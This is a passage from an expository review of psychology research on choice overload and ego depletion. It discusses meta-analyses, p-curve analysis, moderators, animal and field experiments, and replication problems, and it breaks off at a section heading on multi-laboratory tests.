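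Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd answered this criticism in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload* (2011). Their meta-analysis had originally left out the conditions in which people had prior preferences or chose under time pressure, but the journal's reviewers, including one of the three critics, asked them to add these.

The researchers again excluded conditions with prior preferences, expertise or time pressure, and the average effect rose only to 0.04, across 56 comparisons. Excluding a few more conditions that critics might dislike gave 0.07, across 51 comparisons. When they excluded their own studies as well as the first set of conditions, the average reached 0.14, across 37 comparisons, with a confidence interval that still included zero.

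That last figure is more compatible with choice overload than the reply suggests. A symmetrical interval centred on 0.14 that includes zero must also include 0.28, so the true average in those 37 comparisons could be modest rather than negligible. It could not be close to the 0.77 of the jam study.

The reply makes a stronger case about people without clear preferences. Chernev and colleagues had written that overload reliably occurs among them. But people had no strong preferences in 58 of the 63 comparisons, mostly because researchers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar products, and the average effect was still about zero. People who know what they want seem to benefit from a large set, but that doesn't mean it harms everyone else.

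Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd also worried that no experiment could count against the choice overload hypothesis if its supporters could always blame a null result on some missing condition. They accepted that the effect might occur reliably under particular conditions, but wanted supporters to state those conditions in advance.

Chernev and colleagues are right that an average of zero can hide real effects, and the wide variation in results supports them. Their preference for asking when overload occurs, rather than whether it does, is harder to defend because it assumes that the published cases are real. Some may be chance results that were published because they were surprising, and a theory of when overload occurs would then be based on noise. Their own meta-analysis five years later did find a significant overall effect after allowing for moderators, but that analysis also depends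 on how reliable the underlying results are.

### Testing the published results for bias

In 2014, the psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons used the p-curve, a method they had developed, to assess how far to trust experiments on choice overload. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and journals are much more likely to publish significant results.

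The p-curve is the distribution of the p-values that fall below 0.05. If there is no real effect, all of those values are equally likely, so about a fifth should be below 0.01. A real effect makes very small values more common. With 20 people in each group, 38% of the significant results should have p-values below 0.01 if the true d is 0.42, and 71% should if it is 0.91. Researchers can therefore estimate the size of an effect from the significant results alone, even if none of the nonsignificant results were published.

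The three researchers accepted the objection to pooling opposite effects. They separately analysed the 23 results in the 2010 meta-analysis in which more choice did harm and the 31 in which it helped. Of the 54 results, 20 were statistically significant. If the number of options never mattered and researchers had reported everything they tried, only about three would have been significant.

Thirteen of the significant results showed harm from more choice. Only two of those had p-values below 0.01, while six were between 0.03 and 0.05, about what one would expect if there were no real effect. The best estimate of the average harm was small (d = 0.07). Four of the seven significant results that showed a benefit had p-values below 0.01, so the evidence that more choice sometimes helps looks sounder than the evidence that it harms.

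Thirteen results are not many, though. If all 13 had come from experiments on a real effect, and each significant p-value had a 38% chance of being below 0.01, two or fewer would still have fallen below 0.01 about 8% of the time. Simonsohn and his colleagues therefore concluded that the data neither confirmed nor ruled out choice overload under predictable conditions.

The p-curve estimate may also be too low, because researchers sometimes try several analyses and report the first one that gives a p-value under 0.05. This produces p-values just below the threshold, which flattens the p-curve and makes a real effect look smaller. A flat curve could therefore mean either that there is no effect or that there is a modest one that researchers overstated in this way.

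Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) argued in *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure* that the significance tests based on the p-curve lack the properties their inventors claimed. The figure of 0.07 comes from a related procedure for estimating effect size, so this criticism doesn't directly refute it. The criticism is still a reason not to rely heavily on that figure.

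Simonsohn and his colleagues recommended large, direct replications of the original demonstrations, and this advice holds whatever the exact estimate from the p-curve analysis. Unless the basic effect is secure, researchers should check that they can produce it before studying what strengthens or weakens it. The German jam study was such a check, and it did not find the effect.

### What the scatter of results implies

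Zhang and Xu treated the disagreement between experiments as evidence itself. They started from the idea that satisfaction rises as options are added, peaks and then falls. Almost everyone prefers some choice to none, so if too much choice does harm, satisfaction must rise before it falls.

An experiment with only two set sizes can't reveal such a curve. If people are happier with six jams than with 24, satisfaction may fall throughout that range, or it may rise until 15 and then fall. But many experiments with different set sizes might reveal the curve together, because its shape would affect the set sizes at which their results disagree.

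In a simplified example, two groups of people, such as experts and novices, each gain or lose one point of satisfaction per added option unless stated otherwise. In the first version, more options always help one group and harm the other. In the second, both groups are happiest with 12 options, but satisfaction changes twice as fast for one of them. In the third, one group is happiest with eight options and the other with 16. The table shows how much each group's satisfaction changes when a researcher moves them from the smaller set to the larger one.

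| Set sizes compared | Always helps or always harms | Same peak, different steepness | Different peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | +4 and −4 | +4 and +8 | +4 and +4 |
| 10 and 14 | +4 and −4 | 0 and 0 | −4 and +4 |
| 20 and 24 | +4 and −4 | −4 and −8 | −4 and −4 |

When the two groups peak at different numbers of options, they disagree most about medium-sized sets. Both find two options too few and 24 too many, but 14 is too many for one group and too few for the other. If the groups peak at the same number, they disagree least near it. If the lines are straight, they disagree equally at every set size.

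Zhang and Xu proved more generally that, for a broad family of curves, disagreement can be greatest at medium set sizes only if satisfaction has a peak that moves from one situation to another. A moving peak does not always produce this pattern, so it could go unnoticed. If satisfaction follows a parabola, for example, moving the peak changes the results by the same amount at every set size.

They checked the method on simulated data. In 16,000 runs in which satisfaction only rose or only fell, it never wrongly reported a moving peak. When the peak stayed in one place, it wrongly reported movement in just under 1% of runs on average. When the peak moved, it detected the movement about 94% of the time.

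For real data, Zhang and Xu used the 99 effect sizes from 21 articles collected in the 2015 meta-analysis, leaving out three articles whose outcome measure didn't suit the method. They divided each remaining effect by the difference between its two set sizes, sorted the results by the average of the two sizes, and measured how much neighbouring results varied. The variation was greatest where the two set sizes averaged 10 to 12. Zhang and Xu regard this as strong evidence that choice overload exists and that its starting point shifts.

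The hump in the middle is too large to be due to small samples alone. Before any adjustment, the standard deviation of results there was between 0.96 and 1.74, while chance would produce about 0.22 with 80 people per experiment. For the smallest sets it was 0.25, close to the level expected by chance. Zhang and Xu also found the hump when they left out studies one at a time or gave larger studies more weight.

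The hump may still have another cause. The argument assumes that the experiments at every set size covered a similar mix of people and conditions, but nobody arranged this. Chernev compared four chocolates with 16, which averages 10 options and so falls at the hump, and deliberately contrasted people for whom a large set should be good with people for whom it should be bad. If researchers who set up such contrasts tended to use medium set sizes, results would disagree most at those sizes even if the underlying lines were straight.

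Zhang and Xu also use the published effects without adjusting them. Their method can identify which curve fits those effects best, but not whether selective reporting exaggerated the harmful ones, a possibility raised by the p-curve. Their result is better evidence about the form choice overload would take than about whether it is common.

If satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added, the near-zero average effect is no surprise. Going from six options to 24 might raise satisfaction in one group of people and lower it in another. Shops would also have no single best number of options to aim for. Experiments disagree most at 10 to 12 options, but that is not where people are happiest. In the online chocolate experiment, average satisfaction peaked at more than twice that many.

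## When more options do harm

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Chernev and colleagues proposed four factors that might change how many options are too many. They tested these factors on 99 effect sizes, with 7,202 participants in total, and found that all four changed the effect of a large set. Large sets did more harm when the set was complex, when the task was difficult, when people were unsure of their preferences and when they mainly wanted to save effort.

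### Four conditions

A set of options is simple if one is plainly the best and complex if several are attractive in different ways. Misuraca and colleagues describe experiments, published in 1997 by the marketing researcher Ravi Dhar, in which adding attractive options made people less satisfied and less likely to choose anything. Adding unattractive options had the opposite effect. The CD player example in Schwartz's book fits this pattern, since a good rival to the Sony put buyers off and an inferior one didn't.

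Task difficulty covers anything that makes a given set of options harder to choose from, such as a time limit or a confusing layout. In a 2008 experiment by Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar, sorting a large range into categories reduced choice overload. The categories worked equally well with informative names or with labels such as A and B. A label like B doesn't help people find a particular flavour, so the categories must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the range seem more varied.

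The standard example of the role of uncertain preferences is Chernev's chocolate experiment, in which a larger set of chocolates harmed people who had no ideal chocolate in mind and helped people who did.

The decision goal matters because someone browsing can enjoy a big display without working through it, while a buyer has to pick something. In experiments on this, people usually choose between a large and a small assortment. Misuraca and colleagues report that people tend to prefer the larger one if they must justify their choice of assortment, and the smaller one if they must justify the item they pick from it.

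But a person who prefers a small shop would not necessarily do badly in a large one. After Zhang and Xu removed the studies that measured only which assortment people preferred, just two effect sizes on the decision goal remained. The evidence on two of the other moderators also has gaps. The studies of complexity used only two different pairs of set sizes, and no study of task difficulty used a pair averaging between 6.5 and 16 options, the range in which experiments disagree most.

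### Why an overall effect appeared

The 2010 meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues found an average effect of almost exactly zero. Chernev and colleagues found a significant overall effect once they had taken the moderators into account. In simplified form, a model of this kind treats each effect size as a baseline plus an adjustment for each condition:

$$d = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 D + b_3 U + b_4 G + \text{error}$$

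$C$, $D$, $U$ and $G$ stand for complexity, difficulty, uncertainty and an effort-saving goal. If each is scored ½ when present and −½ when absent, the baseline $b_0$ is the effect halfway between presence and absence.

The halfway point can differ from the plain average. Suppose a collection contains twice as many experiments on people with an ideal chocolate as on people without one. With Chernev's effect sizes (−0.36 for people with an ideal and 0.72 for people without), the plain average is zero but the halfway point is 0.18. Both are correct, but the average weights every experiment equally, while the halfway point weights the two groups equally. To estimate the effect on customers, a shopkeeper would still need to know how many of them have an ideal chocolate.

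This kind of rebalancing can't explain the whole disagreement, though. Few of the 2010 comparisons involved people with clear preferences, and giving those comparisons more weight would have moved the average towards a benefit from larger sets.

Modelling the moderators also makes the estimate more precise by removing some of the unexplained variation. In the 2010 data, the average effect had to exceed about 0.10 to be statistically significant. If moderators had explained every real difference between the experiments, that threshold would have fallen to about 0.05, still well above the actual average of 0.02.

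The choice of studies probably matters too. The 2010 collection included unpublished manuscripts, which reported less harm from large sets, whereas the 2015 data apparently came only from journal articles. McShane and Böckenholt (2017) reanalysed the 2015 data in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, and the experiments on set size in their reference list are all journal articles. Leaving out unpublished work will tend to make large sets look more harmful, regardless of the moderators.

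McShane and Böckenholt also accounted for the fact that the 99 effect sizes are not independent. Each article contributed nearly five on average, and those from the same article share researchers, methods and sometimes participants, so together they provide less information than 99 independent results would. After adjusting for this, they found that choice overload varied substantially with both the moderators and the outcome measure. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 conclusion that researchers can use four of the measures interchangeably, although Böckenholt worked on both papers.

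A later thesis by Meurer pooled 112 observations from 13,156 participants and found the largest effects on regret and on the complexity of the choice. Regret harms the chooser, but a shopper who correctly judges 24 jams to be a more complicated choice than six may be no worse off.

### Can moderators rescue any hypothesis?

*Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload* raises the concern that supporters could always add another condition. A moderator with no real effect still has a 5% chance of passing the usual significance test. If researchers try 20 such moderators, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

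Four useless moderators, fixed in advance and tested independently, would have only about a 1 in 160,000 chance of all passing, so luck in the meta-analysis itself is a poor explanation for the 2015 result. But Chernev and colleagues used experiments from researchers who could already have dropped moderators that failed. If ten teams test a useless moderator and only the team that gets a significant result publishes it, a meta-analysis of the published tests will make the moderator appear to work.

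Misuraca and colleagues reviewed 49 articles on choice overload and added to the list of moderators, including brand names. In one experiment, people chose from 6 or 24 mobile phones. Choice overload occurred when the phones had no brand names but not when they carried names such as Samsung and Nokia.

Some moderators are defined so loosely that researchers can use them to predict opposite results, and could then count almost any result as support. Misuraca and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Chernev and Hamilton as evidence that attractive options make a set more complex. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper to support the idea that uniformly good options make choosing easier. Predictions about uncertainty conflict in a similar way. *Choice overload*, an encyclopedia entry, cites work by Hadar and Sood suggesting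 that shops should offer more choice of products people feel ignorant about, such as wine, and less of those they feel they know, such as soft drinks.

Naming the moderator before running the experiment is a fairer test. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2009) did this in the studies of restaurants, charities and music in *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?* For the restaurant study, they offered 80 students a 1-in-40 chance of winning either €30 in cash or a €40 coupon for a Berlin restaurant of their choice. They made choice overload more likely by filling the small set with the most popular restaurant of each cuisine from the large one. Even so, 35% chose the coupon when there were 30 restaurants, compared with 30% when there were five.

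In one of the charity experiments, people received a euro and could keep or donate it. When the charities were little known, 68% of people donated when offered a list of 40, compared with 66% when offered five. When the charities were famous, 93% donated when offered 30, compared with 83% when offered two. Neither difference was significant. Unfamiliar charities should have made choice overload more likely, but they did not produce it.

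Across all the studies, having to justify the choice was the only moderator that made a difference. Being a maximiser made none, although Schwartz's account implies that maximisers should suffer most from having many options. The team tested about nine moderators, so there was roughly a 37% chance that at least one would appear to matter by chance. But Misuraca and colleagues cite separate work in which people who had to account for their decisions were more likely to put off choosing from larger sets. Justification therefore has better support than most of the other moderators.

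### Making the choice easier

If choice overload comes from the effort of comparing options, making comparison easier should reduce it. Seo and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose among posters they had already rated on an 11-point scale. In the first experiment, 17 people chose from sets of 6, 12, 16 or 24 posters, drawn either from the 48 they liked most or from the 48 they liked least. In the second, 28 people chose either from sets built around posters they had bookmarked earlier, as on a shopping site, or from sets with similar ratings but no bookmarked posters.

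The researchers tracked people's eye movements and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. People put less effort into the sets that were meant to be easier. When they liked the posters, they took 5.85 seconds to choose and looked at 69% of the options, compared with 7.38 seconds and 81% when they disliked them. Bookmarks had a similar effect on both measures.

The brain recordings from the first experiment were consistent with this. When people looked at a poster they liked, several of the brain's responses peaked sooner. Their alpha rhythm, a brain wave that weakens when people pay attention to what they see, also dropped less. These differences are weak evidence, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.042 from 17 people, but the gaze results were much stronger.

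Seo and colleagues scored each choice by how far the chosen poster's rating fell below the best rating in the set. This shortfall grew with set size when people liked the posters but hardly changed when they disliked them. The bookmarks did not improve choices from larger sets. The researchers concluded that people had saved the spare effort instead of using it to choose better, so choice overload persisted.

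The part about effort is convincing, but the first experiment is weaker evidence of choice overload than it appears. Ratings varied more within the sets of liked posters, with a standard deviation of 1.07 points against 0.41 for disliked ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, the best of six posters is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 24 is 1.95 above it. Someone who picked at random would therefore fall short of the best poster by an average of 1.36 points with six liked posters and 2.08 with 24, but by only 0.52 and 0.80 with disliked ones.

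That is much the same pattern, and it comes from the scoring. A larger shortfall also doesn't necessarily mean a worse poster, because the best of 24 is usually better than the best of six. Participants also enjoyed choosing more, and were more satisfied, when they were choosing from posters they liked. Someone who saves a second and a half by settling for a poster they like may have made a sensible trade.

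### Frogs that do not choose

A recent animal experiment provides clearer evidence that extra options can stop a choice altogether. Female Cope's gray treefrogs prefer males with long calls, but males in a crowded pond drown one another out, so noise alone could explain poor choices there. In *Choice overload constrains mate choice independent of energetic masking*, Hemingway, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra options separately from the effect of noise. They played 60 females one long call alongside one, three or seven shorter ones, timed so that no two calls overlapped, both with and without the background noise of a chorus.

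Females failed to choose within ten minutes in 7 of 220 trials with two calls (3%), 7 of 216 with four (3%) and 34 of 191 with eight (18%). Background noise had no significant effect on these failures. The jump at eight calls breaks the regularity rule, because adding males made females more likely to choose none of them. Part of the reason may be that some frogs ran out of time. Without noise, the average time to choose rose from 114 seconds with two calls to 163 with eight.

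The frogs' accuracy is less persuasive evidence. In quiet trials, they chose the long call 77% of the time when there were two calls, 47% when there were four and 21% when there were eight. But a frog choosing at random would also do worse with more calls, and Hemingway and colleagues found no decline in the quiet trials after adjusting for chance.

A constant preference for the long call would explain most of the fall in how often female frogs chose it as the number of calls rose. The published percentages seem to count a failure to choose as a miss. If we leave out those trials and combine the quiet and noisy ones, females chose the long call 75% of the time from two calls, or three times as often as the short one. If they kept that three-to-one preference over each short call, they would choose the long call 50% of the time against three short calls and 30% against seven. They actually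 chose it 46% and 27% of the time.

Extra options can do harm without the regret and self-blame central to Schwartz's account, since treefrogs presumably experience neither. The frogs' failures to choose fit the simpler explanation that they had too much to compare. Eight is not a safe estimate of the limit for people, who can read labels and go back to an earlier option.

### Too little choice

In a preregistered experiment, Yeung, Leung and colleagues in Hong Kong offered 652 people one, four or 16 mental-health exercises, which they could also decline (*Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, 2025). The odds of choosing to do an exercise were three to four times as high when people were offered several as when they were offered only one. People were also more satisfied with their decision when offered four exercises (d = 0.24) or 16 (d = 0.36) than when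 offered one.

Both comparisons show that one option was too few. Choice overload would mean that 16 exercises were worse than four. Subtracting one d from the other gives a rough difference of 0.12 in favour of 16, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.31. If the larger menu reduced satisfaction at all, the reduction was probably very small.

Anxious people and those with strong negative emotions were more satisfied with their exercise, and felt it had helped them more, when they had chosen it from the largest menu, which had 16 options. Yeung and colleagues had predicted that this menu would be worse for people who were anxious, depressed or upset, because distress leaves less capacity for comparing options. They call the evidence for the benefit tentative, and suggest that a longer menu is more likely to include something that meets a pressing need. They also found no sign that the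 effect depended on whether people liked having many choices or found them difficult.

These comparisons are weaker because only people who chose an exercise could rate it, and the size of the menu affected how many people chose one. The groups who rated their exercises may therefore have differed despite random assignment. The failed predictions are still informative because the researchers had preregistered them.

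Outside the laboratory, too little choice may be the more common complaint. *Overchoice and motivation* (2023), a chapter in an online textbook, cites a 2022 survey of six countries by Reutskaja and colleagues, in which feeling that there was too little choice predicted dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling that there was too much. A survey can't establish whether the feeling or the dissatisfaction came first, since someone who dislikes what they bought may blame the shop for its poor range. But the result makes it risky to assume that most people would be happier with fewer options.

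Even small choices can matter to people who have few. Misuraca and colleagues describe a 1976 study in a nursing home, where some residents could decide things such as when to watch a film and how to arrange their furniture. Their psychological and physical well-being improved. Like the single mental-health exercise, this example is about going from no real choice to some choice. Very large sets of options could still do harm, but a policy of cutting options could leave people with no real choice again.

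### The same 24 options for two people

Suppose two shoppers each want a jar of pasta sauce. The first knows exactly what they like and can judge a sauce accurately from its label. The second has little idea, so their impression of each jar is its true value to them plus a random error. Value is measured in standard deviations from the average sauce. Assume that values and errors follow bell curves and that the typical error is 1.7 times as large as the typical difference between sauces. Each shopper reads every label, buys the jar that seems best and expects it to be as good as it seems.

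| | Knows what they want | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the pick from 6 jars | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| True value of the pick from 24 jars | 1.95 | 0.97 |
| Disappointment after choosing from 6 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Disappointment after choosing from 24 | 0 | 2.92 |

Both shoppers get a better sauce from the larger set, but the unsure shopper gains only half as much. The disappointment arises because the label on the best-looking jar often makes the sauce seem better than it is. A larger set is more likely to include a badly misleading label.

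If reading a label subtracts 0.03 on the same scale, reading the 18 extra jars subtracts 0.54. The shopper who knows what they want gains 0.68 in value, for a net gain of 0.14. The unsure shopper gains only 0.34, for a net loss of 0.20 before counting the disappointment. So the same shelf can be too large for one person and not for another, even though both spend the same time on each jar.

The unsure shopper could avoid the loss by reading six labels and ignoring the rest, as in the earlier search model. Many people probably do something like this. In the poster experiment, people looked at a smaller share of the options as the sets grew. This may partly explain why the average effect is near zero in experiments on people without clear preferences.

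Removing 18 jars would leave the unsure shopper 0.20 better off. Labels that halved the typical error would add 0.50 for the same amount of reading, making the shopper's pick from all 24 jars worth 1.47 instead of 0.97. They would also reduce the disappointment from 2.92 to about 1.10.

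## The theory that deciding uses up self-control

Better labels make a single choice easier, but they don't help someone whose trouble comes from the choices they made earlier in the day. The best-known explanation for this is ego depletion. Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control and deciding both draw on the same limited inner resource, something like energy. A person who had made many decisions would then have less self-control left for whatever came next.

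The theory can explain decision fatigue only if using self-control depletes it, making choices also depletes it, and this depletion makes later decisions worse. The large experiments have tested only the first of these claims.

### Radishes and unsolvable puzzles

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister recalls reading research on self-control and noticing that people got worse at it the longer they kept it up. Navy sonar operators could not watch a screen attentively forever, even though missing an enemy submarine might kill them. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. Psychologists in the early 1990s mostly compared the mind to a computer, so the idea that mental energy could run low was unfashionable. The name "ego depletion" is a homage to Freud, who thought the self was partly made of energy (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016).

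The most famous test comes from Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998), in *Ego depletion*. Hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh baking, in front of chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. The researchers told some of them to eat only radishes and others to eat only the sweets, then left them alone for a few minutes. Next, everyone tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. This was impossible, and the researchers timed how long people kept trying. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes. The students who had eaten sweets lasted about 19 minutes, and a group that had skipped the food lasted about 21.

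Hundreds of later experiments used the same two-task design. One group does a task that demands self-control, a comparison group does an easier version, and then both do the same second task. The two tasks should have little in common. Tracing figures has nothing to do with chocolate, so if resisting chocolate makes people worse at tracing, both tasks may depend on the same resource. Other theories predicted the opposite. If using self-control switches on a kind of mental program, the radish eaters should have persisted longer, because the program was already running.

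Persistence is an awkward measure of self-control, though, because giving up early on an impossible puzzle is arguably sensible. The radish eaters may also have felt that they had already done enough for the experimenter, in which case they lacked motivation rather than energy.

The same paper also linked choosing to self-control. In another experiment, people who chose to act against their own views later gave up sooner on puzzles. But acting against one's views is uncomfortable, and coping with the discomfort could have worn them out. In a further experiment, people became more passive after a task that took a lot of self-control, an early version of the idea that tired people accept defaults.

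### From resisting to choosing

Ten years later, Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues (2008) tested ordinary choices in *Making Choices Impairs Subsequent Self-Control*. They meant choices where people consciously weigh the alternatives, so someone who orders the same coffee every morning isn't choosing in this sense, even from a long menu.

In the opening experiment, students made 292 choices, such as between a red T-shirt and a black one, or between a T-shirt and a candle. They knew they would get a gift based on their answers. A comparison group saw mostly the same products but only reported which ones they had used in the past year. Each choice was between two products, so the experiment concerned the number of decisions rather than the number of options in each.

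Everyone then sat at a table with 20 small cups of an orange drink made with vinegar and earned five cents for each cup they drank. Vohs and colleagues reasoned that swallowing something unpleasant takes self-control. The choosers drank about two cups and the others nearly eight.

The table shows the paper's main laboratory results. The effect sizes are calculated from the published averages and test statistics, and a positive d means the choosers showed less self-control.

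| What the choosers did | What the comparison group did | People | Measure of self-control | Choosers | Comparison group | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose among products and jobs | Reported past use of products | 30 | Cups of vinegar drink | 2.1 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Chose among products and jobs | Wrote about eight advertisements | 30 | Cups of vinegar drink | 1.9 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Chose among products | Wrote about eight advertisements | 25 | Seconds with an arm in ice water | 28 | 67 | 1.0 |
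| Chose their degree courses | Read about the courses | 24 | Minutes of maths practice | 8.4 | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| Made 35 choices about a psychology course | Read the same material | 40 | Minutes on unsolvable puzzles | 9.1 | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| Made choices about a psychology course | Read the same material | 40 | Minutes of maths practice | 14.7 | 17.8 | 0.7 |
| Configured a computer online | Thought about the options without choosing | 64, including a third group | Seconds spent on anagrams | 379 | 514 | 0.6 |

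Vohs and colleagues improved the method as they went along. The person who timed the ice-water test did not know which participants had made choices, so they could not favour one group. The choices about the psychology course had real consequences, because the instructor changed the course to match them.

The students who chose degree courses practised less for a maths test but solved as many problems as the others, which could mean they worked more efficiently. Vohs and colleagues acknowledged this and ran the last maths experiment partly to address this possibility. In that experiment, the choosers also got fewer problems right and made more errors per problem.

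In the computer experiment, Vohs and colleagues tried to isolate the act of choosing. One group chose the features of a Dell computer, another considered the same options without choosing, and a third clicked on choices someone else had made. The choosers gave up on the anagrams soonest, while the other two groups did not differ reliably. But the researchers had tested 52 people, found an inconclusive result in one analysis and then added 12 more. Adding people after seeing a borderline result makes a false positive more likely, and the final difference between choosing and considering only just reached statistical significance.

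They also ran an experiment in which people created an online gift registry for 4 or 12 minutes. Expecting to enjoy the task reduced depletion after 4 minutes but not after 12. This could explain why another team found in 2006 that people who freely chose their favourite option showed no depletion.

The only evidence from outside the laboratory came from 58 shoppers at a mall in Salt Lake City, who did three-digit sums for as long as they were willing. Those who reported more decision-making that day solved fewer sums, even after adjusting for how long they had been shopping and how tired they felt. The measure of decision-making combined how many choices people had made, how important the choices were and how carefully they had considered them. Nobody assigned the shoppers to make more or fewer choices, so people who put a lot of thought into shopping may have been less willing to do sums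 anyway.

The laboratory effects are large enough to call for caution. With 15 people in each group, a result is statistically significant only if the observed d is at least about 0.75. The first six experiments in the table all gave significant results. If the true d had been 0.62, the average that a meta-analysis later reported for ego depletion in general, the chance of that happening would have been roughly 1 in 300. Either choosing has an unusually strong effect, or the paper leaves out some experiments or analyses that didn't work.

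These experiments measured how many cups of a vinegar drink people drank, how long they endured ice water and how they worked on sums or puzzles. None tested whether people chose worse after choosing a lot. Even if every result in the paper held up, the claim that making many decisions worsens later ones would still need its own evidence.

### Sugar as the missing fuel

The resource was at first only a metaphor. Around 2007, experiments seemed to show that exerting self-control lowered blood glucose and that a sugary drink restored performance. In *Unable to resist temptation*, Gino, Schweitzer and colleagues (2011) repeated both claims and suggested that the same mechanism might explain unethical behaviour.

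Later experiments did not consistently find the drop in blood glucose. In 2012, the psychologist Daniel Molden and his colleagues reported that people did better after rinsing their mouths with a sugar solution and spitting it out. Rinsing can't give the brain energy, but the taste of sugar might make people more willing to try.

Baumeister and his co-workers now accept that the drop in blood glucose has not replicated consistently, and say the role of glucose is much more complicated than they first thought. They still believe that consuming glucose can counteract depletion. They also took an interest in a rival proposal that the body never runs short of glucose during such tasks but limits how much it releases from its reserves.

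### Ariely's papers on cheating

Ariely co-wrote two papers on depletion, both about dishonesty. Neither involved making a long series of choices, so they are about self-control rather than decision fatigue.

The earlier one is *Too Tired to Tell the Truth*, by Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2009). According to Pacific Standard's *The Down Side of Self-Control*, 84 students wrote a short essay. Half had to avoid any word containing A or N, which is very hard, and the rest had to avoid X and Z, which is easy. They then earned 25 cents for each number puzzle they solved. A supervisor marked some students' work, while others marked their own and paid themselves from an envelope of coins. Among students who had written the easy essay, those who marked their own work claimed 25% more correct answers than those marked by the supervisor. Among students who had written the hard essay, those who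 marked their own work claimed more than twice as many.

The second experiment used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. This is easy if the word "red" is in red ink and hard if it is in green. Participants then answered a quiz about Florida State University for money. The experimenter pretended to be running out of answer sheets and offered a choice between a clean one and one on which the correct answers were faintly visible. People who had done the hard version of the Stroop task were more likely to take the marked sheet, and they cheated more. Mead and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable because they don't anticipate this effect.

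The 2011 paper by Gino and colleagues reports four studies. In the first, 101 students watched a silent video of a woman in an interview while unrelated words appeared at the bottom of the screen. Half of the students were told not to look at the words. Everyone then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10 and reported their own scores for payment, while the computer recorded the real scores. Of the students told not to look at the words, 34% overstated their score, compared with 14% of the others.

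In the second study, which used the A and N essay with 97 students, 42% of those who wrote it cheated, compared with 18% in the easy condition. Those who wrote the A and N essay also completed fewer word fragments as "moral", "virtue" or "ethical", which Gino and colleagues took as a sign that they were thinking less about morality. In the third study, with 65 students, the cheating rates were 56% and 30%. Depletion increased cheating only among students whose identity depended less on being a moral person.

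The fourth study tested whether resisting temptation is itself tiring. The 60 students who had not cheated did worse on a later Stroop task than the 32 who had, although the groups had started out about equal. But the students decided for themselves whether to cheat, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The online platform Many Co-Authors publishes unvetted answers from Francesca Gino's co-authors about where the data in their joint papers came from and whether it is available. On its page about the 2011 paper, Schweitzer and Mead answered that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Ariely answered "Don't Know". All three said they had never had access to the raw data and did not have the data needed to reproduce the results. In November 2023, Mead added that Schweitzer had asked Gino for the data, that Gino had said it would take some time, and that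 the co-authors would decide what to do once they had it.

*Do exhausted primary school students cheat more?* reports a large preregistered experiment that a separate team later ran in schools. Some children worked through a 20-minute questionnaire designed to tire them, and their rate of cheating was about 4.4 percentage points higher than that of the other children. The gap in the video study was about 20 points, so the new result supports a link between mental effort and cheating but suggests that it is much weaker.

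Ariely's popular writing connects this research to everyday decisions. In *Understanding Ego Depletion*, Ariely (2012) describes depletion as the sum of the day's decisions, such as getting up early, skipping the pastries and staying late at the office. These are mostly acts of restraint, which fits the original theory, but a reader could easily conclude that any decision has the same effect. He illustrates the theory with an experiment in which people chose chocolate cake over fruit more often while trying to remember a seven-digit number than a two-digit one. He admits that this doesn't really show how depletion works. The participants were doing two things at once, whereas depletion concerns what happens after a task is over.

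### The average before and after correction

A 2010 meta-analysis by the psychologist Martin Hagger and others estimated the average effect of ego depletion at d = 0.62. If results follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the comparison group would do better on the second task than a randomly chosen depleted person about 67% of the time. Only seven of the roughly 200 experiments in the meta-analysis used choices between products as the depleting task, and all seven came from two papers that Vohs co-wrote. The average therefore provides very little evidence about whether making choices depletes self-control.

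The meta-analysis also included only published studies. Publication bias inflates the results of small experiments most, because they need larger effects to reach significance. An experiment with 100 people in each group needs an observed d of only 0.28, compared with 0.75 for one with 15. One way to correct for this is to fit a line through the results:

$$d_i = b_0 + b_1 \, SE_i + \text{error}$$

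Here $SE_i$ is the standard error of experiment $i$, which measures how imprecise its result is and shrinks as the number of people in the experiment grows. The intercept $b_0$ is the effect the line predicts for an experiment so large that its standard error is zero.

In 2015, Evan Carter and his colleagues published a new meta-analysis that included unpublished experiments. The average effect fell to 0.43, and after correcting for bias, they concluded that the true effect might be zero. Baumeister's side replied that the analysis left out most of the published literature and relied on questionable statistics. The statistical complaint is partly justified, because a team that plans an especially exhausting task may test fewer people if it expects a large effect, and the correction would treat that real difference as bias.

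In his essay, Baumeister also defends the literature by arguing that if hundreds of significant results were due to luck, there should be as many showing that people perform better when depleted, and there are almost none. This is convincing only if researchers and journals treat both kinds of result alike. But a researcher who expected radish eaters to give up early and saw them persist longer might well decide the experiment had gone wrong and not submit it.

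New experiments avoid the problem because researchers can commit to publishing the results whatever they are. In *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control*, Xu, Demos and colleagues (2014) ran four studies using tasks common in this research, such as crossing out letters and squeezing a handgrip, and found no depletion. Much larger tests followed.

### Two tests in many laboratories

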